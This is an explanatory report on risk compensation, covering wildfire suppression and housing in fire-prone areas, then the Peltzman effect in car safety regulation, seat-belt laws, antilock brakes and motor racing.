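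The timing is a more serious problem. The 1986–1992 period includes two years before the fires, and by 1991 more than half of the 20 national parks that had to revise their plans were letting some fires burn again. Home buyers would have had to notice the change and act on it within about three years. Baylis and Boomhower doubt that buyers correctly perceive such small differences in protection. Kousky and Olmstead also concede they can't rule out a housing boom confined to land near western forests. The study is reasonable evidence that suppression encourages some building, but the 32% figure is too uncertain to apply to other places or periods.

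### Scenery and cheaper housing

Most people who live in fire-prone places would probably live there even if they had to pay for their protection. If the 2.3% estimate is right, this is true for about 98% of the higher-risk homes.

Many people who move to fire-prone land come for the landscape. Forested ridges in dry, sunny climates are pleasant to live on, but fire spreads easily there. A simple comparison of building on heavily defended land and other land is therefore misleading, because the heavily defended land may be more attractive anyway. Houses also lead agencies to spend more on firefighting, so spending and building would rise together even if firefighting drew nobody to the area.

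Others come because they can't afford to live elsewhere. Harris, writing for the Californian environmental group Greenbelt Alliance, says that supporters of building at the wildland edge usually justify it as affordable. Baylis and Boomhower found larger firefighting subsidies in poorer areas and for cheaper homes, which fits this account better than the popular image of taxpayers defending mansions in Malibu. According to 190 Research Blog's *Building in Harm's Way*, the economist Augusto Ospital blames building in fire-prone parts of San Diego on strict land-use limits as well as insurance prices that understate the danger. Where such limits keep new housing out of safer neighbourhoods, charging for fire protection would make housing more expensive for families with few other places to go.

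### Insurance prices

Buyers can learn about the risk to a house from its insurance premium, but in California premiums have been a weak guide. According to Stanford University (2026), a state law, Proposition 103, kept insurers from charging rates that reflected actual and projected risk. By 2022, at least partly for this reason, seven of the state's 12 largest home insurers had reduced or stopped writing new policies. Meanwhile, some of the cost of wildfire had shifted from people in dangerous areas to policyholders across the state.

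Many homeowners turned to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, which offers limited cover. By June 2025 it had more than 450,000 policies and could in principle owe $650 billion, almost four times as much as in 2021, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025).

In 2025 California finished a set of reforms that let insurers use computer models of future losses and include the cost of their own insurance in their rates. In exchange, they must write more policies in fire-prone areas. United Policyholders' *Inside California's Home Insurance Squeeze* reports that premiums had already more than doubled in many parts of the Santa Monica Mountains after the fires of 2017 and 2018. In April 2026 the state approved a 29.1% increase in FAIR Plan rates, to take effect in October.

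Higher insurance prices should discourage some building, but these figures don't show how many people choose to live somewhere safer. Premiums also don't always reflect a house's risk. According to UC San Diego, researchers who reconstructed the pricing formulas of six insurers found that some set wildfire rates only by zip code, so a house on an exposed ridge can have the same rate as one in the valley below. Even an accurate premium covers only the expected damage to the house, not the cost of the crews and aircraft that defend it.

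### Building codes

Building codes have the best measured results. *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (2022), an NBER summary of another study by Baylis and Boomhower, reports that California homes built after 2008 under statewide wildfire codes are 40% less likely to be destroyed when a wildfire strikes than homes built in 1990. The study's final version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026), compares homes built at different times and under different local rules, which helps to separate the effect of the codes from other improvements in newer houses. The 2021 draft also reports a benefit to neighbours, presumably because a house that doesn't catch fire can't ignite the one next door.

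Building codes could also encourage construction in fire-prone areas if they make buyers feel safer. But with each home 40% less likely to be destroyed, the number of homes would have to grow by two-thirds before as many burned as under the old standard. A more practical limit is that codes for new construction don't protect existing houses.

Many western states leave wildfire codes to local governments, which have little financial reason to adopt them. According to Headwaters Economics, Idaho, Wyoming, Arizona and New Mexico have no statewide wildfire code, and Montana's is optional for local governments. Yet Baylis and Boomhower estimate that homeowners in Montana and Idaho receive more each year through firefighting than those states receive from the main federal cash aid programme for poor families.

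### Charging for protection

From 2014 until it suspended the unpopular fee in 2017, California charged each homeowner in the area protected by its state fire service about $150 a year. At the 5% interest rate that Baylis and Boomhower use, $150 a year forever is worth $3,000 today. That is at least six times the expected firefighting cost for half of the western homes they studied, but less than a quarter of the expected cost for the 1% of homes that cost the most to protect. The fee was the same on a remote ridge as at the edge of a town, so it gave no one a reason to choose the town, and it can't be used to test how a charge based on risk would affect building.

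Baylis and Boomhower suggest a one-time charge on each new home in a sparsely settled area, equal to the expected cost of defending it. Exempting existing owners might make the charge easier to pass and would barely reduce its effect, since their houses are already built. The federal government could also bill local governments for more of the firefighting cost, so that counties would have to consider it when deciding where to allow houses. Either policy would favour building beside existing homes, where one more house adds almost nothing to the cost of fighting a fire.

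### Full suppression in 2026

Federal policy has moved back towards fighting every fire. In January 2026 the Interior Department created the U.S. Wildland Fire Service to take over firefighting from its land agencies. In April, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told officials to begin the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy" for every fire the department manages, as Richards (2026) reported in *Burgum’s wildfire mandate*. The Agriculture Department's Forest Service adopted the same strategy for every unplanned fire in the national forests. Its *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* still allows planned burning and lets crews fight a fire from a distance when they can't attack it directly.

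Officials say that a fast response protects firefighters and communities. Critics say it will let more fuel build up and do little about the few fires that already escape control, Bellisle and Brown (2026) report in *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly*. By late August, fires had destroyed hundreds of homes and other buildings across the West, and some requests for crews and equipment were going unanswered, according to CalMatters' *As wildfires rage, California braces for Trump's firefighting overhaul* (2026).

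If Kousky and Olmstead are right, the new policy of full suppression will speed up building near federal land, provided it lasts long enough for buyers and builders to notice. The effect may be small, because the agencies already fought nearly every fire and because insurance in California is becoming more expensive. Defending a remote house may also cost more if crews now attack fires they would once have only watched, and taxpayers who live elsewhere will still pay most of the increase.

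## Peltzman's study of car safety rules and its critics

A driver can respond to a safer car on the next trip, while builders take years to fill a floodplain or a wooded ridge with houses. Fatal crashes are common enough for economists to look for drivers' response in national death statistics. The best-known attempt is a 1975 study by the American economist Sam Peltzman. Economists now call risk compensation in response to safety rules the Peltzman effect.

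### The standards of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s, the United States government required carmakers to fit new cars with several safety features. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), these included seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Better brakes help prevent crashes, but the other features only make crashes easier to survive.

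Peltzman reported in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that engineering studies implied yearly road deaths would be 20% higher without the required devices. By that estimate, the devices should prevent one in six of the deaths that would otherwise occur. Such studies assume people drive the same way with or without the devices, according to *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of a LibreTexts economics textbook.

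Seat belts also protect only people who wear them. A survey cited by the National Academies found that only 9–16% of drivers in cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years wore a lap belt alone, and 1–6% wore both lap and shoulder belts. Any forecast that assumed wider use would have overestimated the lives saved, even if nobody drove less carefully.

### Why a safer car might be driven faster

Lester Lave and W. E. Weber suggested in 1970 that drivers might offset some of the benefit of a safer car by driving faster. Peltzman developed the idea into a full theory. In it, a driver chooses a level of "driving intensity", which covers speed and anything else that makes a trip quicker or more fun but raises the chance of a crash. The expected harm from driving faster is the added chance of a crash multiplied by the harm a crash would do. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful, so driving faster adds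 less expected harm than before but saves just as much time, which makes a somewhat higher speed worth the risk.

The economist Armen Alchian made the same point with a device that would make driving more dangerous. He proposed mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointed at the driver's heart, and predicted that drivers would tailgate much less.

This reasoning gives the direction of the response but not its size. The LibreTexts chapter shows how a model can produce a full offset, using two equations:

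driving intensity = safety features × accident risk

satisfaction = (1 − accident risk) × driving intensity

When safety features are set at 1, the driver is most satisfied at an accident risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The chapter uses an unrealistically high risk to make its graphs readable.) If safety features double and the driver changes nothing, the risk falls to 25%. But satisfaction now equals 2 × risk × (1 − risk), which is still highest at a risk of 50%. The driver therefore doubles the intensity to 1, which brings the risk back to 50%.

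That result comes from the particular satisfaction formula. In an invented alternative, a driver wants to keep down the combined cost of time and crashes:

total cost = a ÷ speed + b × speed⁴ × loss per crash

Here a and b are constants, and the number of crashes rises with the fourth power of speed. The driver's best speed is proportional to the loss per crash raised to the power −1/5, so it rises only slowly as that loss falls. Suppose new equipment cuts the driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%. If death is the only loss the driver cares about, speed rises by 4.6% and crashes by 20%. Driver deaths then fall by just 4.4%, so the offset is 78%. If death makes up only half of the loss and the rest is repair bills and other losses that the equipment doesn't reduce, speed rises by 2.1%, crashes rise by 9% and the offset is 35%.

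In both versions, pedestrian deaths rise along with crashes, because the equipment doesn't protect pedestrians. Researchers can therefore look for a rise in these deaths even when they can't observe how people drive.

### Forecasting deaths without the rules

To measure the effect of the rules, Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without them. He used statistics from earlier years to relate the rate to income, young drivers and other factors, projected it forward, and compared the projection with the actual rate. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he recalled that his research assistant did the estimation and couldn't find any benefit.

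Peltzman concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that regulation had not reduced road deaths. The figures over time implied that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. His comparisons between places did not show this pattern. In a longer version of the study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman was more cautious and called the evidence "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

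Peltzman's "offsets" also included something other than risk compensation. Some buyers would have chosen safer cars without any rule, so not all the lives saved by belts and padding are due to the rules. This shrinks the measured effect of regulation even if nobody drives worse.

Extra deaths outside cars alone could hardly account for a full offset. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died on American roads each year. If the devices would otherwise have prevented a sixth of the occupant deaths, or about 5,800, deaths outside cars would have had to more than double to cancel the gain. Pedestrians made up a larger share of the dead in Peltzman's period, but much of a full offset would still have to come from extra crashes that killed car occupants.

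The forecast is fragile. If the death rate was 100 just before the rules and 80 seven years later, the number of lives saved depends on how the rate would have moved without the rules.

| Assumed trend without the rules | Forecast after seven years | Actual rate | Deaths apparently prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 3% a year | 81 | 80 | 1% |
| Falls 1% a year | 93 | 80 | 14% |
| No change | 100 | 80 | 20% |

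A difference of two percentage points a year is enough to turn a large benefit into almost none. Researchers can easily produce such a difference by adding or dropping a variable, because incomes, alcohol use and the number of young drivers all change gradually over the same years. This makes it impossible to determine reliably from the statistics which of them changed the death rate.

H. C. Joksch criticized the study in an exchange with Peltzman, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976). He argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with each other, and that important factors were missing. When Joksch reconstructed the equations, they were so unstable that he considered them useless for prediction. He also found that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers disagreed with their accident record.

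But an unstable forecast does not show that the rules worked. They could have saved a sixth of the people who would otherwise have died, or more, or none. To find out, Peltzman's critics had to produce better estimates of their own.

### Motorcycles and better data

Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, changed Peltzman's model in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). He objected to the way Peltzman had combined different kinds of deaths. If more people take up motorcycling, for example, more motorcyclists will die even if car drivers behave as before. Researchers using a model that doesn't allow for this can wrongly attribute the extra deaths to a change in how people drive.

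When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed substitute measures he considered distorting, the result reversed, and the model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He concluded that seat belts and federal standards had saved many car occupants and that regulation had not changed pedestrian deaths. He also found no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars, so his estimate of the offset was about zero.

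Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, took a position between Peltzman's and Robertson's. Their time-series data showed some offsetting behaviour, which supports Peltzman's theory against Robertson's complete rejection of it. But the devices' direct engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" this response, so the offset was well below 100%. They argued that policymakers should ask how much offsetting occurs rather than whether it exists.

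Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. This weakens the 1975 result because the model was Peltzman's own. But Garbacz disagreed with Crandall and Graham over whether there was any offset at all, which suggests that researchers can't measure a small response precisely with national death statistics.

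### Keeler's counties

A country has only one death rate each year, so a study of national trends has few observations. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993), Theodore Keeler instead used data from 2,627 American counties in both 1970 and 1980. He adjusted for differences in income, education, alcohol consumption, fuel sales, population density and distance from a hospital, among other things.

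To measure regulation, he gave each car a relative risk based on its age. A car from before 1966 counted as 1, and one from the late 1970s counted as 0.6, meaning that its equipment should cut deaths by 40% if people drove the same way. He averaged these values across the cars in each state, weighted by how far cars of each age were driven. If newer cars delivered their full benefit, counties in states with older cars should have had more deaths, other things being equal.

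None of Keeler's estimates of the safety devices' effect was statistically significant. He read this as some support for the offset hypothesis, but his tables show that the support is very weak. His main regulation coefficient links a state's average car risk to the logarithm of a county's death rate. It should have been about 1.3 if the devices worked exactly as engineers expected, and zero if there was a full offset. The estimate for 1980 was 15, with a standard error of 22. With the usual margin of about two standard errors either way, the data were compatible with anything from roughly −29 to 59.

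That range includes both a full benefit and no benefit, along with many impossible results. Taken literally, an estimate of 15 would mean that replacing all the old cars in a rural county with late-1970s ones would prevent more than 99% of road deaths. The range is probably so wide because Keeler had data on thousands of counties but only one value for the car fleet in each state, and the mix of old and new cars didn't differ much between states. His failure to find a benefit is therefore not evidence that drivers cancelled it.

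Robert Chirinko and Edward Harper also re-examined the question in *Buckle Up or Slow Down?* (1993) and concluded that offsetting behaviour was large enough to weaken the effect of safety rules. Their conclusion, like those of the earlier studies, depends on whether a statistical model can separate drivers' response from everything else that affects road deaths.

### Seat-belt laws

State seat-belt laws gave researchers a better comparison because they took effect at different times. New York passed the first in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed within about eleven years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) combined the dates of these laws with records of belt use and road deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997.

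They examined deaths inside and outside cars separately. A driver's seat belt can't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if more of them die when drivers start to buckle up, riskier driving is a likely reason.

The main difficulty is that danger also affects belt use. People are more likely to buckle up on bad roads or in bad weather, and a state where deaths have risen may campaign for belt use. A simple comparison between states can therefore make belts look harmful. In Cohen and Einav's data, such a comparison showed that 10% more belt use went with about 1.1% more deaths among car occupants. When they compared each state with itself over time, 10% more use went with about 0.5% fewer deaths.

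Even that comparison can mislead if drivers change their belt use as the roads in their state become more or less dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the part of the change in belt use that the laws caused, a method called instrumental variables. The method works if the timing of the laws had little to do with recent deaths. They argue that the timing depended mostly on the political calendar, such as whether a legislature was busy with gun control or taxes that year. With this correction, they estimated that 10% more belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 1.3%.

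They found no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars. They could reproduce earlier findings of risk compensation, but these disappeared once they corrected for the effect of danger on belt use. They reached the same conclusion from a smaller set of data on the number of accidents.

The laws did save fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, depending on the form of the equation, compared with the official estimate of 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, it would have cancelled between 46% and 73% of the expected savings.

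But careless driving probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Earlier studies found that cautious people were more likely to obey belt laws, and they have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them. An official estimate that treats them as average drivers will therefore be too high. But deaths outside cars are an incomplete test of compensation. A driver who speeds on an empty highway endangers mainly the people in the car, and those extra deaths would appear as a smaller benefit to occupants. The results show that belt laws saved some lives, but riskier driving could still have reduced the number of occupants saved.

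Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and also found that the laws reduced occupant deaths by 4–6%. They then added 22 years of data and used a newer method that allows a law's effect to vary between states and over time. According to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, their updated estimate is a 5–9% reduction under primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

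Primary laws matter because most of the benefit depends on getting people to wear the belts already in their cars. Cohen and Einav estimated that primary laws raise belt use by 22 percentage points and secondary laws by 11. Under secondary laws, police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason.

### Wilde's fixed level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. Under his 1982 theory of risk homeostasis, which came up earlier with the mask experiments, people have a target level of risk. If so, a new car safety device can't lower risk for long unless it also changes that target.

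In Peltzman's theory, drivers weigh safety against other things they want, such as speed and pleasure, rather than aiming for a target level of risk as they do in Wilde's. A safer car lets them have more of each. The extra danger they take on may offset 100% of the safety gain, as Peltzman believed it did in 1975, but the theory also allows an offset of 10% or 50%. Evidence against Wilde's claim therefore doesn't necessarily count against Peltzman's.

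The long fall in road deaths counts against the idea that drivers keep to a fixed target level of risk. LibreTexts reports that American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, a drop of 32%. Death rates per resident, per registered vehicle and per licensed driver show the same trend. These rates matter because drivers could have used the added safety to travel further, which would have kept their yearly risk the same even as deaths per mile fell.

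A defender of the theory could reply that the target level of risk has fallen, perhaps because richer people value their lives more. That may be partly true, but it doesn't easily explain the seat-belt results. Deaths fell when states passed belt laws in different years, so the target would have had to drop in each state at about the time its law took effect. And if the target can move whenever death rates do, the theory no longer predicts what a safety measure will achieve.

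The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) cites a federal estimate that vehicle technology accounts for half of the improvement in death rates since 1960. Social and demographic changes, efforts to change driver behaviour and better roads each contributed less. Under a strict version of risk homeostasis, drivers would also have to cancel the benefit of the better roads.

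### Official estimates of lives saved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, credits them with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 (*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*). It values the benefits over the whole period at $17.3 trillion in 2019 dollars, compared with costs of about $1 trillion (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024).

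These figures don't settle the argument about risk compensation, because they rest largely on the assumption that drivers don't compensate. NHTSA (2015) explained the method behind an earlier total of 613,501 lives saved by vehicle safety technologies from 1960 to 2012. The agency starts with the people who died in crashes and uses the known effectiveness of each device to estimate how many more would have died if the same vehicles had lacked it. This method keeps the number and speed of the crashes the same. If drivers would have been more careful in less protective cars, the estimate is too high, just as official figures for levee savings are too high if people built houses because of the levee.

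Still, by this estimate, a full offset would now have to be much larger than in 1975. About 36,650 people died on American roads in 2018, and adding the 40,000 deaths that the standards are estimated to prevent in a year gives roughly 77,000. For the standards to have saved nobody, drivers without them would have to be careful enough to prevent more than half of those deaths. Peltzman's conclusion in 1975 required extra caution to prevent only about one death in six. Even if behaviour cancels half of the official benefit today, the standards save about 20,000 lives a year.

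ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reported a later and far larger estimate by Robertson. He calculated that federal and state policies had saved 5.8 million lives from 1968 through 2015, almost ten times an official estimate for a similar period. Charles Farmer, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, considered this much too high. For Robertson's figure to be right, yearly deaths would have had to reach the hundreds of thousands without the policies. Like Peltzman's finding that the rules had saved nobody, it depends heavily on a forecast of what would have happened without regulation, which no one can observe.

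### Peltzman's later view

Peltzman has conceded much of the criticism of his methods. In the 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He maintained, however, that it had given a provocative answer to a good question. In his view, his critics accept that drivers respond to safety rules but still dispute how much they respond in particular cases.

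Peltzman also rejected the idea that he had ever opposed seat belts, calling it "a complete misunderstanding" of his work. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Trump Is Deregulating in the Wrong Way* (2025), an interviewer asked whether the Peltzman effect means only that a regulation's benefits may be overestimated, not that they disappear. Peltzman agreed and said he always tells people who ask about cars, "Wear your seat belt, please."

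## How drivers and racers respond to safer vehicles

National death rates reflect the behavior of millions of people, so they can't show whether any particular driver became less careful after getting a safer car. Peltzman's finding of a full offset came from data of this kind. Suppose half of all drivers respond to better brakes by following the car ahead more closely, and the other half don't change. The death rate could be the same if every driver responded half as much, or if nobody responded and the brakes worked less well than engineers expected. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to follow individual drivers, and preferably watch them drive.

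### Who buys the safer car

Data on individuals are harder to interpret when drivers choose their own equipment. A cautious parent may pay extra for airbags, but so may someone who drives fast and expects to need them. Hoy (2023) points out that it isn't clear in advance whether higher-risk or lower-risk drivers will buy a voluntary safety device.

Differences between drivers who buy a safety device and those who don't can outweigh the effect of the device. Suppose cautious drivers have two injury crashes a year per 1,000 people, reckless drivers have six, and a new device has no effect. If the cautious drivers buy it and the reckless ones don't, cars with the device will have 67% fewer injury crashes than cars without it. If the reckless drivers buy it instead, cars with the device will have three times as many, and it will seem to have made its owners drive more dangerously.

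### Airbags and antilock brakes in Washington State

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to address this problem by studying drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when buyers could still choose whether to have airbags. They also studied antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking during hard braking so that the driver can still steer.

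A survey firm asked licensed drivers about themselves and their cars, and the researchers matched the answers to state records of reported crashes. The sample had 1,307 drivers. About half had been in a crash, a far higher share than in the general population, so the researchers weighted the data to correct for it. Over five years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 switched to one with antilock brakes.

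The researchers jointly estimated each driver's choice of equipment and chance of a crash. Like Cohen and Einav in their study of belt laws, they used instrumental variables: insurance discounts for the devices and whether the driver had owned another vehicle with the same device.

Married drivers and those with some college education were more likely to have airbags, but drivers whom insurers consider risky, such as young men and people with traffic violations, were not. Winston and colleagues concluded that safety-conscious people tended to buy airbags and antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had given up the added safety to make faster trips.

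The data don't support that last step well. Only 16 of the 646 crashes in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. The researchers estimated that airbags cut the yearly chance of such a crash by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. With the usual margin of two standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a 70% reduction to a 30% increase. As with Keeler's county data, failing to detect a benefit doesn't show that drivers cancelled it.

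The estimated offset also depends on how much airbags were expected to reduce injuries. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues compare their best estimate, a 20% reduction, with a government prediction of up to 40% fewer injuries, and conclude that there was considerable offsetting. But earlier in the paper, they give the government's engineering estimates as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Compared with the government's 20% estimate for injuries, their own estimate implies no offset.

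Past ownership may also be less independent of crash risk than the method requires, because someone who has bought two cars with airbags may be unusually careful. The researchers also had no data on how fast anyone drove. They cite a 1995 study by Peterson, Hoffer and Millner that found injury claims rose on car models after airbags were added, but note that later researchers questioned whether rental cars had produced that result. If a model becomes popular with rental companies in the year it gets airbags, its claims can rise because different people are driving it.

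### The Munich taxis

Researchers can avoid self-selection by deciding who gets which car. In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without antilock brakes. According to their summary, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they wanted to test a prediction of Wilde's risk homeostasis theory that antilock brakes would not reduce crashes because they do not change the risk drivers accept. They collected crash records from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

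Drivers with antilock brakes had slightly more crashes than drivers without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that they drove faster, braked very hard more often, took sharper turns, kept less accurately to their lane and got into more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in some conditions.

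An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting antilock brakes to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10–15%. Judged by the number of crashes, the taxi drivers offset all the benefit. But the taxis with antilock brakes had different types of crashes. Evans writes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented, which suggests a net reduction in harm. Vrolix reports that when Aschenbrenner and Biehl analysed a further year of the company's crashes, they found no difference in number or severity between cars with and without the brakes, though the cars with antilock brakes had more crashes on slippery roads. The trial is good evidence that the drivers changed their behaviour, but it does not show whether they cancelled the whole benefit.

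Taxi drivers also have more reason than most to drive faster when their brakes improve. A quicker trip leaves time for another fare, and they brake often enough to learn how well the brakes work. Vrolix describes a similar pattern in Oslo, where Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the route between the city and its airport. Taxis with antilock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others. At 80 kilometres an hour, that is about 13 metres closer. The drivers were not randomly assigned their cars, so some of the difference may reflect which drivers had the newer taxis.

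Private motorists may respond less. NHTSA lent drivers cars with recording instruments for two months, one month with antilock brakes and one without. Brake type made no significant difference to any measure of their driving. When the agency measured speeds on public roads, it again found no sign that drivers with antilock brakes behaved differently. It concluded that compensation did not explain an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes among cars with antilock brakes. However, a month may be too short for an ordinary driver to learn to rely on brakes that behave differently only in a hard stop.

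Antilock brakes had mixed results in American crash records. Evans compared seven General Motors models from 1991, which didn't have antilock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which did. On wet roads, the newer cars were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in hits from behind could occur even if people drove the same way, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room.

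Evans also found about 22% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 39% more rollovers, relative to other crashes, although both figures have wide margins of error. This is nearly the reverse of what Peltzman described, in which drivers gain protection but put pedestrians in more danger. The difference may be partly because the brakes let drivers steer around pedestrians, who could then be safer even if people drove more carelessly.

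### Seat belts on a Dutch freeway

Seat-belt laws mainly affect people who wouldn't otherwise wear a belt, so a useful test is to see how those people drive when belted. Janssen did this in the Netherlands in 1994 on a 105-kilometre freeway route. According to Vrolix, drivers who normally went without a belt drove faster when required to wear one. In a follow-up, people who had recently started wearing belts still showed signs of driving faster and following more closely.

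A driver who wears a belt can speed up and still be much safer, so this is compatible with Cohen and Einav's finding that belt laws save lives. According to research that Vrolix cites, belts reduce a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40–50%. To cancel a 45% reduction, drivers would have to crash 82% more often. If the number of crashes rises with the fourth power of speed, as in the invented example used earlier for car safety equipment, someone who used to drive at 100 kilometres an hour would have to drive at about 116. Researchers can detect a much smaller increase in speed than that.

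### Motor racing

Economists can study responses to safer cars more cleanly in racing than on public roads, because organisers record every crash and the drivers are all highly skilled. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Sobel said that he and Nesbit could in effect test how "the same drivers, on the same tracks" responded to safer cars.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, meaning that riskier driving fully offset the added protection. But few people race in Formula One, so there were few casualties to count even in a dangerous decade, and the estimate could easily have missed a moderate rise or fall.

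*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, drove more recklessly when their cars were safer. The study used public race and accident records from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Total injuries still fell, according to the conclusion quoted in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010), so the reckless driving offset only part of the safety gain.

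Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied races before and after NASCAR made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint, which keeps the head from snapping forward in a crash. They found more accidents on the track and a greater risk to spectators and pit crews. But the restraint "almost completely eliminated" serious injury to drivers, according to the study, as quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The drivers therefore lost little of their protection, while their extra crashes endangered people who didn't have a restraint.

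### Why competition can enlarge the response

Racers have much more to gain than commuters from giving up a little safety to go faster. Going 0.1% faster in a three-hour race saves 11 seconds, which may decide who wins, while going 1% faster on a half-hour drive to work saves 18 seconds, which hardly matters.

Competition also adds a trap that a driver alone on the road doesn't face. Suppose two equally good racers compete for a $100,000 prize, and each wins half the time if they drive alike. A racer who pushes harder than the other wins 60% of the time, which is worth an extra $10,000 on average. Each racer's expected injury cost is $5,000 at a normal pace, and pushing harder adds $12,000 to it. That is more than the $10,000 gain, so neither racer pushes harder.

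New equipment then halves the cost of injuries. A normal pace now has an expected injury cost of $2,500, and pushing adds only $6,000, so each racer does better by pushing whatever the other does. Since both push, each still wins only half the time, but each racer's expected injury cost is $8,500, which is $3,500 more than before the equipment. The equipment would have saved each racer $2,500 at a normal pace, so the added danger offsets 240% of that saving. A lone driver who speeds up gets home earlier, but the racers gain nothing from the extra danger because each cancels the other's advantage. People have raised a similar concern about competing AI developers.

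The example shows that competition can lead racers to more than offset a safety gain, but not that it usually does. In both NASCAR studies, drivers had fewer injuries despite racing for prizes. The outcome depends on how much extra speed improves the chance of winning and how much danger it adds.

Even if these results are accurate for racers, they may not apply to ordinary drivers. People who choose to race probably accept more danger than most, and those who reach the top can feel small changes in how a car handles. On the track, they don't face speed limits or the risk of losing a licence, and their team repairs the car. Aggressive driving also attracts television viewers, which gives organisers a reason to tolerate some of it. Most commuters have little to gain from getting ahead of other cars and would have to pay for any damage.

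### Which features drivers notice

Drivers can respond only to a change in danger that they notice or believe in, and Hedlund's review listed a measure's visibility as one of the factors that affect compensation. Vrolix reports that Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, also expected drivers to respond more to features that prevent crashes than to those that make crashes less harmful.

Drivers can feel the effect of better brakes or winter tyres whenever they slow down on a wet or icy road, but they get no feedback from a collapsible steering column until they crash. Lund and O'Neill argued in 1986 that features drivers can't feel in normal driving should therefore have no effect on how they drive. Sagberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Oslo, where drivers compensated more for antilock brakes than for airbags.

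In the Formula One study, by contrast, the drivers' response was larger when the analysis looked only at changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. This makes sense if racers, unlike most motorists, knew exactly how much protection their cars gave and often thought about being killed. The response seems to depend on whether drivers are aware of the protection, and feedback from the pedals is only one way to become aware of it. Janssen's drivers, for example, knew they had put on a belt, even though a belt doesn't make a car easier to control.

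People also respond when danger becomes more noticeable. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Vrolix reports that road deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier level over about a year as drivers got used to the change.

But a measure that drivers can easily see can still work well. Vrolix cites a review of studies of street lighting. On roads that had been unlit, lighting reduced fatal accidents in the dark by an average of 64%, although about a fifth of the estimates in the review showed more accidents. Drivers may well go faster on a lit road, but on average the added risk is much smaller than the safety benefit of the lighting.

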